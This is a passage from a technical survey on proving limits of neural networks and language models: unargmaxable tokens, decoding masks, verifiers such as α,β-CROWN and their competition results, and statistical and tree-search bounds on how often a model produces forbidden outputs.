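Later evidence on language models mostly agrees. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformers and found no unargmaxable words. A LessWrong post, *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random*, offers weak evidence to the contrary. Its author drew 3 million random vectors h for the open model GPT-J, and 510 of the 50,257 tokens never won. However, a token that wins only in a narrow region can easily lose 3 million random draws. The 510 included " SolidGoldMagikarp",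 which GPT models were notoriously bad at repeating, but also 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks. It would be surprising if GPT-J were unable to write that many of them.

Outsiders can also run the exact test, even if the developer keeps W secret. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that every list of logits a model returns lies in the same d-dimensional subspace. Someone who collects enough of these lists can reconstruct the subspace and check whether any point in it gives a particular token the highest logit.

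An unargmaxable token is probably the simplest provable learned constraint. The proof uses only the trained values in the output layer and does not require knowing what any of the d coordinates represents. In a model without biases, a developer could create one deliberately by replacing a token's output vector with the average of all the others. The proof would no longer apply once further training changed W.

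### The softmax rank limit

Vocabularies are usually much larger than d. Grivas lists 4,096 coordinates for 100,276 tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 8,192 for 256,000 in Command-R. This restricts which combinations of logits can occur. A table of logits with a row for each prompt and a column for each token is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Converting the logits to log-probabilities with softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one.

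*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the true log-probabilities of a language have a rank above d + 1, no weights can match them for every prompt. This theorem follows from the architecture and, like the others, does not single out any particular token. The architecture also limits which complete rankings of the tokens are possible. With four tokens, d = 2 and no biases, only 12 of the 24 rankings can occur, and the weights determine which 12.

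Yet an output layer without biases can let every token come first, even with d = 2. Grivas notes that scaling all output vectors to the same length puts them on a sphere, where none lies inside the hull of the rest, so every token can win. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that when d is at least 2, some weights give the most likely next token a probability arbitrarily close to the correct one. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. These results are about what some matrices can do, so ruling out unargmaxable tokens in a particular trained model still requires running the test on that model.

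Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more harm during training. Training computes how each logit should change and passes this signal, the gradient, back through W to the earlier layers. In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the gradient lost between 95% and 99% of its size on the way. They also trained models on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. With d = 576 and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, training failed at every learning rate they tried, although weights that solve the task exist. So a model that never produces some output in testing may not have learned to produce it, and more training could change that.

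### Setting probabilities to zero in the decoder

A developer can also exclude outputs without looking at any weights, by putting a mask in the decoder. Each step works as follows.

1. The network computes its logits as usual.
2. The program works out which tokens may come next.
3. It adds 0 to the logits of those tokens and −∞ to all the others, the form of mask that *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines.
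4. Softmax turns −∞ into a probability of exactly zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.
5. The decoder picks a token, and the process repeats.

(Replacing a forbidden token's logit with 0 would not work, because exp(0) is 1.)

In constrained decoding, the list in step 2 often comes from a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with the tokens 0 and 1. A valid text has five digits and is either 00000 or any string that starts with 1, so there are 17 valid texts. At the first step the mask permits both digits. If the decoder picks 1, the mask still permits both at the other four steps. If it picks 0, the mask removes 1 from every later step, so the text has to be 00000. The decoder cannot produce 01101 whatever the logits are, so this guarantee holds even if the weights change,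 unlike the one from the output matrix.

The mask also distorts the probabilities of the valid texts. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step, so each of the 32 five-digit strings has probability 1/32. Generating whole strings and discarding the invalid ones would produce each valid text with probability 1/17. With the mask, the decoder picks 0 first half of the time, and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0, so 00000 comes up with probability 1/2. The mask permits the first 0 because some valid text begins with it, but doesn't account for the 15 of 16 possible continuations that are invalid.

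The exact correction is to multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid text. In the example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the correct odds of 1 to 16. Calculating the chance for real grammars requires too much computation, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one in KL divergence than masking alone, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The guarantee still holds because the correction only reweights permitted tokens.

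Even a perfect correction would describe only the model's behaviour among valid texts. If a model gives a forbidden token a probability of 99%, the mask divides that probability among the permitted tokens, and a reader cannot tell from the result what the model would have written without the mask. Nor can a reader tell from the output how highly the model ranks an unargmaxable token, which might be its second choice every time.

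Masking now slows generation fairly little for simple formats. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the speed of two 8-billion-parameter models when they had to write JSON, a common data format. With eight requests at a time, Qwen3-8B slowed from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063, less than the predicted drop of at least half. Masking is harder with grammars for programming languages, because many tools have to parse many times at every step to find the valid tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) presents a method that computes the mask 300 to 700 times faster than the best earlier tool on such grammars.

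### Forbidden strings and forbidden meanings

A model can still write a string after the decoder masks the token that spells it, for example by writing "c" and then "at" when the token "cat" is masked. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) calculates that there are more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split its own abstract into Llama 2 tokens. To ban a string, the decoder has to compare characters. After "ca" it must mask every token that begins with "t", and at every step it must mask tokens such as "scatter" that contain the whole string. It must also mask duplicates, since different vocabulary entries can have the same spelling, as *GRID* (2026) points out. If the decoder does all this correctly, the string cannot appear, whatever the prompt, the weights or the sampling method.

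A guarantee that the output will be *valid* text is slightly weaker. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Decode-Time Grammars* that a mask does not guarantee that the model ever finishes, and a length limit can cut a valid text off halfway. Valid text can also be wrong. In one of their tests, the model wrote 90 database queries with no restriction on column names, and every query referred to a column that did not exist. Their system prevents this error by permitting only names that exist in the database, but it generates text about 17% more slowly than without constraints. The model can still pick an existing column that has nothing to do with the question.

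Excluding a meaning is much harder than excluding a string, even setting aside the problem of defining the meaning. A model that cannot write "cat" can write "feline", "c-a-t" or the word in another language. A strict grammar may not help. JSON text fields can hold any message, and even a format that permits only the digits 0 and 1 can carry any message in code if the output is long enough. A mask can rule out a meaning if it permits only a short list of complete replies and somebody has checked each of them. That works for a customer-service agent with four possible actions, but it would stop a general chatbot from writing freely.

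## Proofs about a network's actual weights

Proving that a token is unargmaxable takes only the output layer, but most learned constraints depend on every layer. To prove one of these, a verifier has to follow the calculation from input to output with the trained values filled in. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

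h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Someone looking for a mechanism would notice that x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ always have opposite signs. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the two neurons are never active together, and y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Two numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart, so the claim is true.

A verifier can prove the claim without this insight. The fastest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound on every value the network computes. Over the unit square, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same bounds, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too weak to prove the claim. The upper bound of 2 counts both neurons as 1 at once, although h₁ is 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and h₂ only at (0, 1).

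The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the square into two halves. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₁ is x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two halves cover the square, so y never exceeds 1.

This split matches the mechanism because it separates the inputs that activate h₁ from those that activate h₂. But the program splits there only because the range from −1 to 1 includes zero, where ReLU bends. It would also split on a neuron with no intelligible role if that neuron's range included zero.

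Changing h₂'s weight on x₁ from −1 to +0.6 gives h₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + x₂). At (1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.6, so y is 1.6 and the claim is false. The architecture is the same, so no argument from the architecture alone could have proved the claim for the original network. The verifier's procedure still works on the new network. The same split gives y = 1.6x₁ in one half and y = 0.6x₁ + x₂ in the other, which proves that y never exceeds 1.6, even though both neurons can now be active together.

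### Exact encodings

One way to automate such proofs is to turn the network into a list of constraints for a general-purpose solver. Weighted sums are already linear equations. A ReLU is not linear, but a switch a that is either 0 or 1 can describe it exactly. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

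With a = 0, these constraints force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. With a = 1, they force h to equal z. The verifier adds the constraint y > 1.5, and the solver searches for values of x₁ and x₂ that satisfy all the constraints.

The original network's two switches have four possible settings. If exactly one switch is on, y is at most 1. If both are on or both are off, x₁ equals x₂ and y is 0. No setting allows y > 1.5, which proves the claim. For the changed network, the solver returns a counterexample such as (1, 0).

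Every neuron whose input can have either sign doubles the number of settings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, settings. Solvers rule out most settings in bulk. The verifier NeuralSAT, for example, records each combination of neuron states it finds impossible and skips every later case that contains it (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). But the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time.

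### Replacing the bend with straight lines

Linear bound propagation is slower than intervals but much more precise. The best-known version, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the original network, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds the two, x₁ and x₂ cancel, and it obtains y ≤ 1 without any split. Intervals record only how large each neuron can be, whereas the lines also record how it depends on the inputs.

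In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. The maximum of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to calculate.

The lines are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim. In the changed network, h₂'s input is never negative, so h₂ is exactly 0.6x₁ + x₂. Adding the upper line for h₁ gives y ≤ 1.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, a bound that can be as high as 2.1. A verifier using only these lines could not prove the true claim that y stays below 1.8.

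| Method | Original network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | y ≤ 2 | y ≤ 2.6 |
| Straight lines | y ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2.1 |
| Split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | y ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1.6 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1.6 |

Interval bounds get worse quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had a verifier use intervals instead of CROWN for some of the intermediate layers. The final bounds shifted by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. They were still sound, but a bound that loose proves very little. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods which overestimate in this way "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

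The slope α of the lower line is free, and a good choice can make a large difference. For the original network, the lower lines give

y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)(x₁ − x₂).

If one slope is 1 and the other is 0, this proves only that y ≥ −1. If the slopes are equal, it proves that y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. A method called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of search used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor search can make the bound weaker but not false.

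### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too weak, a complete verifier combines them with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
2. Calculate bounds for the whole input region, and stop if they prove the property.
3. Otherwise, pick a neuron whose input can have either sign and split the problem into two cases. (With few inputs, it can be better to split the range of an input instead.)
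4. Calculate bounds for each case and discard the cases in which they prove the property.
5. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Given enough time and exact arithmetic, this settles any such question about a ReLU network, because the network is linear once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed.

Each case adds a condition, such as x₁ ≥ x₂, that the bounds have to take into account. Over the whole square, h₂'s input, x₂ − x₁, can be as high as 1. To use the condition, the verifier adds β(x₁ − x₂) to this input for some β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative where x₁ ≥ x₂, so any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on x₂ − x₁ there. With β = 1, the sum is 0, so h₂'s input is never positive in this half, and h₂ is off whenever h₁ is on. The verifier thus derives the key fact in the mechanistic explanation by choosing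 β.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It starts with α-CROWN and moves to branch and bound if the bounds are too weak, choosing the slopes α and the multipliers β together by gradient methods. This avoids running a linear programme for every case, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. For small networks, the verifier can also use the exact encoding with switches, and it can add constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. A 2025 addition removes parts of a case that the verifier has already proved safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* quotes the verifier's developers as saying that this more than halved the running time on some control-system stability problems. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to certify circuits in vision models.

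### Training a network to be provable

How hard a property is to prove depends on the network's weights as well as the function they compute. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it has more neurons whose sign is uncertain. The outputs stay the same, but the property becomes harder to prove.

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers on the training examples. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a region around each example, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. It therefore favours weights that make the bounds tight.

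The toy network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Suppose its task is to measure the distance between x₁ and x₂. Using intervals alone, we can prove only that y ≤ 2. If training lowers both output weights from 1 to 0.75, we can prove that y ≤ 1.5 the same way, but the network then outputs 0.75 at (1, 0), where the right answer is 1.

In principle, the sacrifice may be avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* mentions theorems showing that networks can approximate a function in a way that makes interval bounds precise enough to verify them. But the networks these theorems construct are probably exponentially large.

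In practice, training a network so that its robustness can be proved makes it considerably less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used recent methods to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. The first classifier, which sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, whereas networks trained without regard to proofs exceed 95%. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

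A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.3% of its answers. It reached its 1,000-second time limit on another 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If all the undecided cases were robust, the totals would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the narrow one. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it within the time limit.

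### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and received none if it ran out of time. Ladner and colleagues then scaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks received 100.

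α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, which makes 3,164 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it received no penalties for wrong answers. PyRAT solved 2,679 problems and came third. NeuralSAT solved almost as many, 2,637, but also gave 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

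The 94% figure overstates what verifiers can do in general. Almost a third of the problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small networks that α,β-CROWN solved completely. Without it, the share is 91%. The designers of several benchmarks also selected problems for difficulty or removed those with easily found counterexamples, so the share is weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed on a network that somebody wanted to use.

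The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the inputs range over | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | All states of a control task, within limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Boxes around sentence embeddings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
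| VGG16 | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels of a photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to a photograph | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 to a photograph | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes to a photograph | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Much of the success comes from branching. Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting into cases. It proved 544 properties, little more than a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of branching, because SuperSimple may have failed on some benchmarks for unrelated reasons and some benchmark designers had removed the problems that CROWN alone could prove.

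Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a verifier that always reported a proof, whether or not it had found one, would do very well. ACT also came tenth overall and gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its vision-transformer result needs independent confirmation.

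When two tools disagree, the competition rejects a claimed proof only if the other tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can be accepted if no tool finds one. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to write out their proofs. A much simpler program could then check each step, and users would no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

### Size of the network and size of the region

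The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, more than the smallest version of GPT-2. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of it, but each property covers only small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet they account for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. Their designers had made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing layer normalisation with the simpler batch normalisation.

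So the number of parameters is a poor measure of what verifiers can handle. The type of calculation, the number of inputs that vary and how far they vary can all matter more. For example, some of the competition's image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers vary in their input, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems.

Verifying large networks takes a lot of memory as well as time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network whose hidden layer has 262,144 neurons. Its weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but verifying it for 2,048 inputs at once needed almost 27 gigabytes, because the verifier also stores the coefficients of all its lines. Dividing the weights and coefficients between two graphics processors halved the memory that each one needed. In branch and bound, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights among more processors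 only helps up to a point.

Most of these proofs cover inputs near a chosen example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and letting each change by up to 2/255 in either direction gives a box with sides of 4/255. Covering all possible images would take about 10⁵⁵⁴³ such boxes. Most of those images would look like noise and have no correct label, so we couldn't specify what the network should output for them.

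A certified accuracy of 66% means that a verifier completed a separate proof for each of 66% of the test images, so it does not guarantee anything about the next photograph. A user could run the verifier on a new photograph, but without the correct label, the verifier could prove at most that the network gives the same answer throughout the surrounding region, and that answer could be wrong.

Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs. Each ACAS Xu property applies to whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. When researchers first verified these properties, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within about two minutes each. The properties in the cersyve benchmark cover even more, since they must hold for every state of the system within fixed limits. These proofs come closest to a claim that a trained network "cannot" do something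 at all, but they concern small networks with two to six inputs.

### Language models

The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to text without verifying a language model. Sentence-BERT, a large network, first converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier then predicts, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence that asks this, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and computed the smallest box containing all their embeddings. The verifier has to prove that the classifier classifies every point in the box as this question.

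It does not cover Sentence-BERT, so the embedding of a new paraphrase might well fall outside the box. The 662 refutations have a similar limitation, because the point where the classifier fails may not be the embedding of any sentence.

Verifying a transformer itself is harder. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but an attention step multiplies them by numbers calculated from the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that the verifier therefore has to bound products of two uncertain quantities, as well as a softmax.

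Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, recover some of the lost precision by using the constraint that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose intervals put the weights of three tokens between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Without the constraint, the first two could tie at 0.5. But since the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3, so the first token always gets the most attention.

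They applied their method to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, while allowing small changes to the embeddings. In the first layer, they certified that the most-attended token stays the same in 70.2% of the cases they tested. The highest possible figure was 72.7%, because their attacks changed the token in the other cases. They also ran the whole model on 50 prompts and checked whether the predicted next token stays the same. It did for 45 prompts against the 20 strongest candidates, but for only 20 prompts against the full vocabulary.

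Zhang and colleagues describe all their certified results as sound, but those for the whole model fall short of a proof. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and needs a bound on the error. They estimated this error from samples and doubled it for safety. Their attacks found no counterexample to any certified result in 450 tests, but attacks can miss counterexamples. The certified region is also small. It extends only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest embedding that a different token would produce, so it contains no other typed prompt.

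The same method becomes slow and imprecise for larger models. For the second layer of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium, it certified 41.1% of cases, although attacks succeeded in only 9.1%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Ladner and Althoff chose a more meaningful region. For each word in a sentence, they took the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, so the region includes actual rewordings. But because they checked one layer at a time, they did not carry this region through the model. They drew a separate region around sampled internal states at each layer and verified the layer's stand-in network within it. They did this for GPT-2 and for parts of larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

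Combining such results into a proof about the whole model requires showing that everything a layer can output lies inside the region assumed for the next layer. Ladner and Althoff's regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at the sixth layer of GPT-2. Enlarging them makes the bounds looser, which requires larger regions in later layers. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining parts of the model to tighten the bounds, which would be a form of certified training for language models.

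According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), researchers working on larger language models mostly settle for certifying a filter around the model, estimating how it behaves on a distribution of prompts, or monitoring its actions while it runs. These approaches can be useful in practice, but they do not establish what the transformer itself computes in the worst case.

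## Bounds on how often a language model produces an output

Running a language model on one prompt at a time is enough to bound how often it produces a forbidden output, and is much easier than verifying the model over a whole region of inputs. Some of these bounds require only the model's outputs, while others also use its next-token probabilities. The trained weights determine the result in both cases, but computing the bound doesn't require inspecting them.

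### Counting outputs

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 outputs from a model and none is forbidden. If each output has probability q of being forbidden, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^1000. The value of q might be zero, but it might also be 0.1%, which would give this result 37% of the time. The chance falls to 1 in 200 when q is about 0.53%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, turns this reasoning into bounds on q. If x of n outputs are forbidden, the upper limit is the value of q at which x or fewer forbidden outputs would have probability α/2. The lower limit is the value at which x or more would have probability α/2. The confidence level is 1 − α. When x = 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit, in the form that Nazeri and colleagues use for language models, is

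1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

If none of 1,000 sampled outputs is forbidden, the upper bound on the rate of forbidden outputs at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.005^(1/1000), or about 0.53%. A service that sends a million replies a day could pass this test and still send about 5,300 forbidden replies daily. If one of the 1,000 outputs had been forbidden, the confidence interval would be 0.0005% to 0.74%.

An ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the sample, can mislead when the sample contains no forbidden outputs. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap interval then runs from zero to zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact but often wider than necessary, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

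With no forbidden outputs, the 99% limit is roughly 5.3/n, so ten times as many samples make it ten times smaller. After 10,000 clean outputs it is 0.053%, and getting below one in a million takes about 5.3 million. (Researchers have also tried to estimate such rare outputs from a model's internal structure.)

The 99% confidence level means that, over many such tests, at least 99% of the intervals contain the true q. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) explains, for a similar test, that the confidence level is not the probability that this particular q lies below the limit. The tester also has to fix the number of samples in advance, and the guarantee does not hold if someone repeats the test until the output does not appear and reports only that run. The samples must be independent as well, so a thousand paraphrases of twenty requests do not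 count as a thousand prompts.

The bound covers only the prompts and settings that the tester sampled. Nazeri and colleagues gave one model the same prompt at two temperatures, and found no harmful replies at 0.7 but four at 1.0. The choice of prompts matters even more. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always produces a forbidden output and the others never do. A test on 1,000 random prompts then has a 90% chance of missing every bad prompt. The limit of 0.53% would still be correct, but a user who knows a bad prompt would get the forbidden output every time.

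In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to estimate which outputs prompts can make a model produce. They sort outputs into N categories, for instance by length. If a category has probability at least p, the chance that m samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one such category is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten categories and p = 1%, 528 samples bring this bound below 5%. Cheng and colleagues call a category unreachable, at the stated confidence, if no sample falls in it. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that the category's probability is below p when prompts come from the sampled distribution.

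### Searching the tree of continuations

Sampling ignores most of the information in a model's next-token probabilities. Anyone who can read them can multiply them to get the exact probability of any reply. All possible replies to one prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token. The whole tree is far too large to search, but part of it is enough for a bound:

1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
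2. Take an unresolved text. If it is complete, check whether it is forbidden. If it is unfinished, run the model once and replace the text with all its one-token continuations.
3. Add up the probability F of the forbidden replies found so far and the probability U of everything unresolved.
4. Repeat until U is small enough or the budget runs out.

At any point, the true probability q of a forbidden reply satisfies

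F ≤ q ≤ F + U.

The lower bound holds because every reply counted in F is forbidden. The upper bound holds because it also counts everything unresolved as forbidden. No probability is left out, because the probabilities of a text's continuations add up to the probability of the text itself.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing a command. The commands "rm" and "chmod", which delete files and change permissions, are forbidden. After five runs of the model, the tree looks like this:

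| Part of the tree | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "ls -la" | 0.30 | Permitted |
| "ls" | 0.18 | Permitted |
| "echo ~" | 0.10 | Permitted |
| Everything that starts with "rm" | 0.12 | Forbidden |
| Everything that starts with "chmod" | 0.05 | Forbidden |
| Everything else | 0.25 | Unresolved |

So q lies between 0.17 and 0.42. The search can count all replies that start with "rm" without completing them, because no later token can make such a reply acceptable. For a rule without this property, the search could count only complete replies.

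Wadhwa and colleagues' program always expands the most probable unresolved text. They prove that no other order resolves every text above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. The program can also discard improbable tokens to save memory, and the bounds remain sound because it counts the discarded probability as unresolved.

The tests covered five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of forbidden output: email addresses from a leaked collection, insecure computer code and toxic text. Each test used 300 prompts with system instructions that pushed the model towards the forbidden output, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The results for toxic text, with replies of at most 32 tokens, were as follows:

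| Model | Average bounds on the probability of a toxic reply | Prompts proved above 10% | Prompts proved at or below 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9%–32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21%–43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61%–99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68%–97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76%–98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" if the probability of a forbidden reply is at most 10%, so a "safe" prompt can still produce one. The search is better at proving prompts unsafe than safe, because a few probable forbidden replies can be enough to show that a prompt is unsafe, while showing that it is safe requires accounting for replies that make up nearly all of the probability.

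Computing the bounds for one prompt took about two minutes for toxicity or code. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 took under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor (two for the Llama model). Email prompts took only a few seconds each, because addresses are short and one continuation is often much more likely than the others. For Qwen3-4B, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of leaking an address were 48.3% and 48.7%.

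Open-ended text is harder to bound because its probability is spread over so many replies. When Wadhwa and colleagues made Qwen3-4B's toxicity search resolve everything above 0.01% instead of 1%, runs per prompt rose from 82 to 4,068, but the average gap between the bounds fell only from 27 to 18 percentage points. At that rate, this method won't bring the upper bound down to one in a million.

A decoder that discards improbable tokens makes the tree much smaller. For insecure code, 144 of the 300 Qwen3-4B prompts remained undecided under plain sampling, compared with nine at temperature 0.7 with only the most probable tokens kept (top-p 0.8 and top-k 20). Greedy decoding gives each prompt a single reply, so generating that reply is enough to decide the prompt.

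Models that reason at length before answering pose the opposite problem, because their replies can run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and searched only the tree of answers that followed. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 samples of reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check. In 80 of these, the answer still had a proven chance above 10% of being insecure. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the risky line.

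### Finding rare outputs

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but they compute only the lower bound and target much rarer outputs. Their program uses the model's internal activations to guess which branches will turn harmful, and explores those first. A bad guess wastes time and weakens the bound but cannot make it false, because the program adds a reply's probability to the bound only after the oracle has flagged that reply.

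The experiments tested a handful of harmful requests on Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mostly with a short list of forbidden phrases as the oracle. Each search could generate 1,000 tokens. For one request to Phi-4, that was enough for only about a dozen ordinary samples. None were harmful, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful output ran from 0 to 26%. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a request to the Llama model, the best lower bound was 6 × 10⁻⁷. Each experiment, covering several temperatures and other settings, took about an hour on one H100.

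Every token in the replies from this search was among the ten or twenty most probable at its step, so a decoder restricted to those tokens can still produce a harmful reply. Ordinary sampling would almost never have revealed this. A bound of 10⁻¹⁴ has little practical importance by itself, and it is unsurprising under plain sampling, which can produce any finite text.

In a later version of their work, Wadhwa and colleagues compared their search with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 prompts per task. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, their search proved that 47 prompts exceeded the 10% threshold, while the other method proved this for 20. The threshold favours a search that starts with the most probable text, so this result does not show which method is better at finding very rare outputs.

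Both methods fix the prompt and use a rule or classifier to determine which outputs are forbidden. Results for other prompts require repeating the search or sampling prompts from a distribution.

### Model checking and the unexplored part

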